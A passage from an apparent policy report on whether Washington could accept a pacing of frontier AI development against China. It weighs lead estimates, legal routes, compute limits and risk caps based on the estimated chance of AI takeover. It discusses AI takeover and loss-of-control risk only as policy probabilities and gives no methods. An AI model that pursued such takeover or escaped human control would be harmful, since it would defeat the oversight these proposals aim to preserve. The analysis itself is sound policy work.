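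Anthropic's six-week delay is some evidence of sincerity, since it gave rivals time to catch up and took time the company could have spent training. It was also a small sacrifice compared with the slowdown Amodei wants others to accept. Sacks is right that a company can pause alone, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have done so. But his answer does not address the problem the employees described in July, which is that a company that pauses alone for long will lose customers and staff to one that does not.

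### Why no lead may ever seem large enough

Several people in Washington told Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, that the United States should first use export controls and measures against distillation to get further ahead, and would then feel comfortable slowing down. Qian asked how far ahead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

According to Qian, officials consider China's other strengths as well as how many months its models trail American ones. Some of these strengths, such as talent, electricity and data, might help China catch up. Others, such as popular open-weight models and the spread of AI through industry, might make up for weaker models. A longer American lead in models removes none of these strengths, so officials can stay just as worried even if each new measurement shows China further behind. "Get ahead first" then becomes a permanent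 reason not to regulate the speed of development.

Several of the strengths look smaller when Qian examines whether they would speed up Chinese frontier work during a slowdown:

- **Talent.** Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Leading Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth of American salaries, and at the end of 2025 DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff.
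- **Electricity.** Industry uses almost two thirds of China's supply, and chips are the scarcer input anyway.
- **Data.** Surveillance produces enormous amounts of raw data, but developers increasingly need specialised data for the later stages of training. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that those stages took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026.

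The talent figures count only people who had already arrived. They leave out the fall in new arrivals, which would matter more the longer a slowdown lasted. Qian's test also does not cover some officials' concerns. A senator who worries that Chinese factories will make better use of AI would not be reassured that factories do not help train models.

Trump's comments after the September summit seem to support Qian. He believes the US lead is already between one and two years, as large as the one Anthropic hopes for in 2028, and he treated it as a reason to concede nothing. A simpler explanation is that he thinks the danger is a hoax, so he has no reason to slow down however large the lead is. Qian's argument applies better to officials who take the risks seriously and still say that the time has not come.

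### When caution is reasonable

Such an official could reply that a large margin is sensible because nobody knows the true gap. Estimates vary widely, Chinese companies might hide their best models, and a mistake could be impossible to correct.

A simple calculation shows how much this reply can justify. Suppose the best estimate of the lead is seven months with a standard error of three months, and a slowdown costs the United States one month of lead for every month it gives up. An official who wants to be 95% sure of staying ahead needs a margin of about five months (1.65 × 3) on top of whatever the slowdown costs:

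| Months given up | Lead needed for 95% confidence | Lead needed for 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 10 months |
| 3 | 8 months | 12 months |
| 6 | 11 months | 15 months |

With this invented standard error, an official who required 95% confidence could accept a slowdown that set the US back a month or two today, but would have to refuse one that set it back three. At 99.9%, even one month would be too much. High stakes can therefore justify refusing now, but they also imply a definite number at which the official should change their mind. Qian could not get anyone to name such a number.

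An official who demands near-certainty about China ought to be just as cautious about losing control of American models. Estimates of that risk are much less certain than estimates of the gap between Chinese and American AI, and a mistake about either could be impossible to correct.

### Who would have to agree

Even a president who wanted a slowdown could not order every kind of it alone. The main options need different people's consent:

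| Measure | Who has to agree |
|---|---|
| One company pauses its own training | That company |
| Several companies slow down together | The companies, with protection from antitrust law |
| The government stops a model from reaching foreign users | The president, under export control law |
| A lasting legal limit on training in the United States | Both houses of Congress and the president |
| A treaty with China | The president, two thirds of the senators voting, and China |

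The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so a court might treat competitors that agreed to hold back better products as an ordinary cartel. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Amodei has asked Washington for a waiver so that rivals can coordinate on safety. The Justice Department can tell companies that it does not intend to sue, but customers and state governments still could. Congress could pass an exemption, but a willing administration might not have to wait for one, because the Defense Production Act of 1950 gives companies a defence against antitrust claims if they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has approved for national defence.

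A president can do a good deal with existing laws. The June ban on Anthropic's models shows that the White House can act against a particular product within days. But it had to rely on export control law, because the United States has no law on AI safety. Export control law covers what leaves the country or reaches foreigners, so it would be a much weaker basis for limiting how much an American company trains in an American data centre. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Harry Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authorisation from Congress. A president who capped training without that authorisation would risk a similar case.

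Executive orders are also easy to undo. Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI on his first day back in office. Congress would have to pass a law for companies and foreign governments to expect a limit to last, and ending debate on a bill in the Senate usually takes 60 of 100 votes.

The Constitution requires two thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, or 67 if all of them vote. Neither party has nearly that many seats, and 34 opponents could block an agreement even if most of the country supported it. Presidents often avoid this by making agreements on their own authority, as Trump did with Xi in September and November. Such a deal would be quicker, but the next president could drop it, and it could not by itself create new legal duties for American companies. Congress can also approve an international agreement by ordinary majorities in both houses.

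### Pressure for limits

AI became a major issue in the November midterm elections, and candidates of both parties distanced themselves from data centres that Trump supports. Voters complained about electricity bills, water supplies and the loss of farmland. Barack Obama urged Democrats to campaign on a plan for AI safety, child protection and workers who might lose their jobs. Republicans then lost ground.

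Most of this anger would not easily turn into support for a frontier-only slowdown. Such a rule lets companies keep building data centres, which many communities are trying to stop. It would do little for voters worried about electricity bills or for those whose jobs an existing model can already do. Politicians who want to respond to these voters have more direct options, such as restricting construction.

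Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by mid-September, and Garekar found no firm plans among its leaders. The ideas in circulation ranged from rules on biological and nuclear threats to a ban on superintelligent AI. The rules would restrict dangerous uses without slowing general progress, while the ban could stop frontier training altogether, depending on how the law defined superintelligence. The administration has instead been asking Congress for a national standard, proposed in March, that would override state AI laws it considers too burdensome.

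Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), sets out five principles for a federal law. Companies would have to assess risks before each new training run and before using a model internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models, and a regulator could ban the release of any that were too dangerous. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies. These three principles would not directly limit how fast capabilities grow, although a failed assessment could delay a training run. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the other two would. One is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and the other is pacing the frontier itself.

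The December pledge already contains weaker, voluntary versions of the testing and auditing that Amodei wants, but nothing like his speed limit, which Congress would have to pass and Trump would have to sign.

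## What terms could make a slowdown acceptable in Washington?

The terms most likely to satisfy Washington would preserve the US compute lead and let American developers speed up again if China did not slow down. Beijing would find these terms hard to accept, and the right to speed up again would be of little use if American companies needed many months to do so. Smaller agreements on testing and accidents are easier to reach, and the two governments have already made a few, but almost no such agreements would slow AI development.

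### Slowing by no more than the lead

Amodei's plan of September 2026 has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where antitrust law is an obstacle. Democratic governments also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

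Amodei says companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects, because a longer delay could let those projects move ahead. With a seven-month lead, American developers could give up seven months of progress in total, not seven months every year, and would then be level with China. The rule does not make China slow down too, but it limits the United States' loss to its existing lead.

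To allow more time for a slowdown, Amodei wants tighter limits on chips and chip-making equipment, action against smuggling and rented data centres, better protection of model weights, and measures against distillation. In his November essay he backed three export-control bills, which Mowshowitz identifies as the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills. By IFP's figures, ending distillation would double the US lead from 6.5 months to 13, and with it the time available for a slowdown.

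However, much of the extra time from these measures might come too late. Kumari reports that Amodei expects them to widen the lead over the next three to five years, but fears that a dangerous group of agents could appear within six to 12 months. Defences against distillation could help sooner, if they work as well as the early evidence suggests.

Amodei also wants Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model to help build the next one, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, with an exemption for safety work. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement takes off, so the waits would total only 12 weeks.

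On the same assumption, the waits Amodei wants the law to require would total 12 to 18 months, more than the current American lead. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited. Still, a strict version of his law could break his own rule about the lead unless the lead grew or China adopted a similar wait.

Nvidia would object to the tighter controls because it would lose sales. Others object to slowing down at all. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) agrees with Trump that whoever wins AI wins. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei writes at length about making AI trustworthy but doesn't say how to make the officials who would control it trustworthy. Some readers think the United States can afford more caution than Amodei allows. In *The AI Industry Has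 Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto argues that China is too far behind for pacing to endanger the Western lead, and Mowshowitz thinks China would struggle to push the frontier much further by itself.

### Would a wider lead make Beijing less willing to join?

Amodei argues that a wider lead would give both countries more room to negotiate limits later, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic similarly expects that a lead of 12 to 24 months would help its efforts to discuss safety with Chinese experts.

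The earlier payoff example only partly supports this. With a 5% risk of disaster and an 80% American chance of winning, the United States and China could agree on any terms worth between 42 and 72 to the United States. If the American chance of winning rose to 90%, the range would move to between 61 and 91 but stay just as wide, so a bigger lead would get Washington better terms without making a deal more likely. China would have more reason to abandon those terms if it later caught up. Washington would also be less willing to accept an agreement worth nothing to either country, because it would gain from signing only if the risk of disaster exceeded 21%, up from 17%.

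The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* argues that asking the United States to slow down while widening its lead is contradictory. It cites a mathematical model of a two-country race, produced by KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI. In one of the model's four outcomes, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to take advantage. That outcome ends if the follower comes to see a catastrophe as more damaging, but not if its chip supply is cut.

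A model cannot settle how Chinese leaders would behave, and chip controls could slow a sprint even if they did not prevent it. But the result fits Singer's view that Beijing might change its mind if Chinese companies saw catastrophic risks in their own AI systems. If export controls slow the development of those systems, Chinese companies will see such risks later.

Tighter controls need not end talks. Washington issued its rule on rented chips on November 16, and three days later Xi and Trump still agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. But that agreement required Beijing to give up very little, much less than a joint slowdown would.

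Before the September talks, China's state broadcaster CCTV published what many observers took to be Beijing's conditions. According to the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), one was that the two countries distinguish "a genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition". Under that distinction, controls that Washington defends as a way of staying ahead count as competition, even if they also allow more time for safety work. A wider US lead would therefore probably not stop Beijing from discussing accidents, but it would make a joint slowdown look more like containment. And if Qian is right that no lead ever feels large enough, Washington might keep widening its lead and never propose a slowdown.

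### A limit that depends on what China does

The AI Futures Project has proposed a rule that would limit the risk each company creates, not how fast it works, and would adjust to Chinese behaviour. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's work over a given period leads to an irreversible takeover by AI. The government would combine their estimates and require the company to stay below a maximum. The United States would lower the maximum if China adopted similar regulation and raise it if China accelerated.

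A deal in which both countries regulate their AI industries would be less unfair than a rule that binds only American companies. China would get a safer American industry in return for regulating its own, and American companies would not have to stand still while China overtook them.

The group gives an example of how strict the limit might be. It supposes that companies working at full speed would take 1.5 years to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats the best human experts at almost everything. The chance of an AI takeover during that time would be 75%. Regulation might reduce that to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead. Spread over three companies and 18 months, a 40% risk is roughly 1% per company per month. Without a limit, the same calculation gives about 2.5%.

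The assessors would therefore have to distinguish a monthly risk of 1% from one of 2.5% for systems that nobody has built before. The group admits that such judgements are subjective and that the public risk report it cites contains no numerical estimates. It considers the risk limit the best approach in the long run but would start with simpler rules, such as its compute floors.

Many people who fear AI would find the limit far too loose. The group points out that US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Companies would object that a government could use subjective assessments to punish a firm it disliked. Anthropic has reason to worry about this after the White House banned two of its models in June.

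Beijing also might not believe the threat to relax the limit. If the president accepted the group's figure of 75%, carrying out the threat would mean choosing a probable catastrophe to avoid falling behind. A president who thought the risk was tiny could make the threat convincingly, but would have little reason to impose a limit.

### Who would judge China's progress, and how fast could American companies restart?

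The US government can test Chinese models once they are public, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Unreleased models are harder to assess because officials would have to rely on spies, leaks and estimates of Chinese compute. The government has also spent little on this kind of work. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the budget of the US counterpart to Britain's AI Security Institute at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget.

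American companies know a lot about Chinese models, but they would be poor judges of whether China had accelerated, because finding that it had would free them from the limit. Public measurements are too unsteady to use alone. They pointed to a shrinking American lead in August 2026 and a growing one by November. Washington could reduce arguments by choosing the tests in advance and acting only when several gave the same result, but it would then react more slowly.

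The time needed to react determines how much of the lead a slowdown can safely use. Suppose officials take three months to notice that China is getting too close and one month to decide what to do, and companies then need four months to take back their chips and complete new training runs. These are invented numbers, but they show how a delay of eight months eats into a seven-month lead:

| American speed until the restart takes effect | Chinese speed | Lead lost during the delay | Lead left to spend beforehand |
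|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Three quarters | 2 months | 5 months |
| Half | Full | 4 months | 3 months |
| Halted | Three quarters | 6 months | 1 month |
| Halted | Full | 8 months | None |

A right to resume protects the US lead much better in a moderate slowdown than in a complete halt. If American companies halted while China kept its speed, Washington would have to order the restart before the halt even began in order to protect its lead.

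Companies could restart faster if they kept data, code and staff ready for the next training run. The AI Futures Project treats stockpiled data as a way around a halt, but it would also make the right to resume more useful. The group warns that if a long international agreement collapsed, the leftover compute could cause a very sudden burst of progress. So a fast restart would protect the American lead but bring back the danger more abruptly.

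The pauses so far provide little evidence of how long a large restart would take. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI and Anthropic paused training on new models after the hacking incidents they disclosed in July, and largely restarted after strengthening their safeguards. Anthropic has since moved the start of its next big training run from November to January. Nothing suggests that either company had to take chips back from customers to restart.

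### Limiting compute instead of frontier models

A common ceiling on models would eliminate the United States' lead in models but not its lead in compute. A limit on total compute would do roughly the reverse. Companies could build the best models their chips allowed, but the two governments would restrict how many chips each country had or how many factories could make.

A compute limit would be easier to check than a limit on the pace of self-improvement because inspectors can count chips, although present estimates of China's total are very uncertain. Amodei compares a limit on pace to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in which Washington and Moscow capped their missiles. The New Indian Express replies that satellites could count missiles, while a data centre where a model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. It adds that the 1963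 nuclear test ban left out underground tests because other countries could not reliably detect them from a distance.

The terms would decide whether a compute limit protected the American advantage or removed it. Suppose the United States has ten units of compute and China has one, which matches IFP's ratio for the two countries. The last column uses the earlier estimate of 3.25 months per doubling and ignores the help China gets from drafting:

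| Terms | American compute | Chinese compute | Ratio | Model lead from compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both freeze | 10 | 1 | 10 to 1 | 10.8 months |
| Both may double | 20 | 2 | 10 to 1 | 10.8 months |
| Each may add five units | 15 | 6 | 2.5 to 1 | 4.3 months |
| Each may have up to ten units | 10 | 10 | 1 to 1 | None |

A freeze or equal percentage growth would preserve the lead that Washington values. An equal allowance of new chips would remove more than half of that lead. Setting the same maximum for both countries would eventually remove all of it if China could get enough chips. Such a maximum would be worse for the United States than a common ceiling on models, because the United States would lose its advantage in compute too.

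Even by accepting a freeze, Washington would give up some of the lead it could otherwise gain. Suppose that without an agreement American compute doubled in a year, while China added only the compute it produced itself, one fiftieth of what the US added. The ratio of American to Chinese compute would rise to about 17 to one, and the American lead from compute would grow to about 13 months, roughly 2.4 months more than under a freeze. If China also kept buying and smuggling chips, the US would gain less lead without an agreement, so it would give up less by accepting a freeze.

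The two governments would also have to agree on the starting ratio of US to Chinese AI compute. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the US share of the world's AI compute at 75% and China's at 15%, a ratio of five to one. If a treaty fixed that ratio when the true one was ten to one, China could double its compute and the United States would lose about 3.25 months of its lead.

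Unlike a frontier-only limit, a compute limit would also affect the use of existing models. China could not spread AI through its factories as quickly if it had fewer chips to run the models. This answers the worry that a slowdown restricts what Americans do best while leaving Chinese strengths untouched. However, a country can still get more out of its chips by using smaller models.

A limit on chip production would cost the US economy much more than a frontier-only limit. Nvidia would sell fewer chips, cloud companies would build fewer data centres, and customers would pay more for scarce computing power. Communities that oppose data centres might welcome this, but Trump and the companies' investors would not. It would also need the cooperation of Taiwan and South Korea, whose factories make most of the processors and memory.

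Beijing would object most to the ratio. Japan accepted 60% of the American battleship total in 1922 and came to resent it, while a ten-to-one ratio would give China only 10% of American compute. A ratio that slowly became more equal might be easier for Beijing to sign, but Washington would then be agreeing to give up its lead on a set schedule.

One variant of Plan A would keep joint control of chip supply but let algorithms advance freely. The AI Futures Project lists compute supply among the things a government could restrict, and suggests that Washington could use the Defense Production Act to restrict it at home. Under this variant, regulators would not have to decide which research ideas are too dangerous. If the countries kept their present chips, it would also preserve more of the American lead than a common ceiling on models would.

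It might not slow progress very much, though. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates a sixfold yearly gain from better algorithms. If each doubling is worth 3.25 months of progress, that gain alone would produce more than eight months of progress a year with no new chips. The true figure would probably be lower, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms.

Hidden chips would also become more useful. After two years of such gains, the roughly 69,000 H100 equivalents that China might hide under Plan A could do work that would take about 2.5 million today. Washington might like this variant because it would protect the US compute lead, but the US would have less time before cheating became dangerous.

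### Small agreements that could lead to a slowdown

Amodei would begin with narrow agreements with China, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons, then move on to testing before release and perhaps a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. According to Kumari, Amodei thinks any agreement should either have strong verification or be narrow enough that breaking it would not give a country a decisive military advantage.

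The US and Chinese governments have made narrow agreements before. *AI race needs a brake pedal* cites their November 2024 agreement not to leave decisions about nuclear weapons to AI. Neither country had to give up any AI capability, which helps explain why they could agree. A ban on AI help with biological weapons would be similar, and it would not slow AI development.

Besides the incident channel, the September summit produced a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). CBS News reports that the governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. These channels could keep an accident from becoming a military crisis, but they do not oblige anyone to stop training AI models.

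Changing what Chinese officials believe might help bring about a slowdown. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, says the United States could greatly influence China by honestly showing what it is observing. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, therefore wanted American officials to begin the September talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack and take questions. In the KU Leuven model, this kind of evidence would do more to stop a Chinese sprint than another chip restriction. The briefing would somewhat embarrass the United States, and officials would have to keep useful hacking methods out of it.

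Shared tests for dangerous capabilities could slow development only if a failed test had consequences. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent has promised sets no consequences for failing, but it would still be useful preparation. *AI race needs a brake pedal* notes that nine of the 12 leading AI companies have set thresholds for extra caution but have no common benchmark, so the word "dangerous" in a treaty today would mean something different to each company. A common test would also give both governments a way to describe the limit they were negotiating.

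The Center for American Progress made five proposals for the September talks:

- An "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns, which became the incident channel.
- An agreed definition of the security threats that would require the two countries to slow down.
- A regular working group on pacing, with officials, scientists and companies from both countries.
- A commitment to publish research on keeping AI under control.
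- A joint statement by Trump and Xi about the danger of losing control.

None of these would slow development immediately, but the definition and the working group deal directly with pace. They would also test the objection Bessent raised on September 8: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If he means this as a prediction, a working group would let the US find out whether it is true without slowing its own development first.

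Publishing safety research carries a small risk to the American lead because, as with the AI Futures Project's publication rule, the results could help Chinese developers build stronger models. The center argues that the United States might still gain, even if China published nothing, because Chinese developers could use the research to make their own models safer.

CCTV's other condition was that the United States apply its rules to its own companies first, including through outside audits. The American companies partly met it in December by promising to hire external auditors. Audits at home would remove one of Beijing's reasons to refuse while barely reducing the American lead. However, Mowshowitz warns that companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. Beijing might not accept audits with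 such gaps as proof that the rules are real.

### Britain's planned Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants its members, which include the United States and China, to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene, developers should disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts should check how companies manage those risks, and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of criminals.

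Most of the compact would prepare for a slowdown by giving governments better information. It sets no limit on training, compute or the pace of research, so the United States would lose little or none of its lead. Trump could still object, since he told Pacific leaders in November that he opposed global rules that might constrain AI. The G20 works by consensus, so Britain would probably have to weaken the text to get his signature.

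The compact may also come late. Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to secure it at the summit in Manchester on November 27 and 28, 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, he admits that the world cannot wait until then to act. Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami, which would give governments something to work on before the summit.

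As part of the compact, Burnham wants countries to accept that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". If governments took this to forbid AI from building its successor without human involvement, it would be a version of Amodei's speed limit. It would probably restrict American companies first, because they are closest to building such systems.
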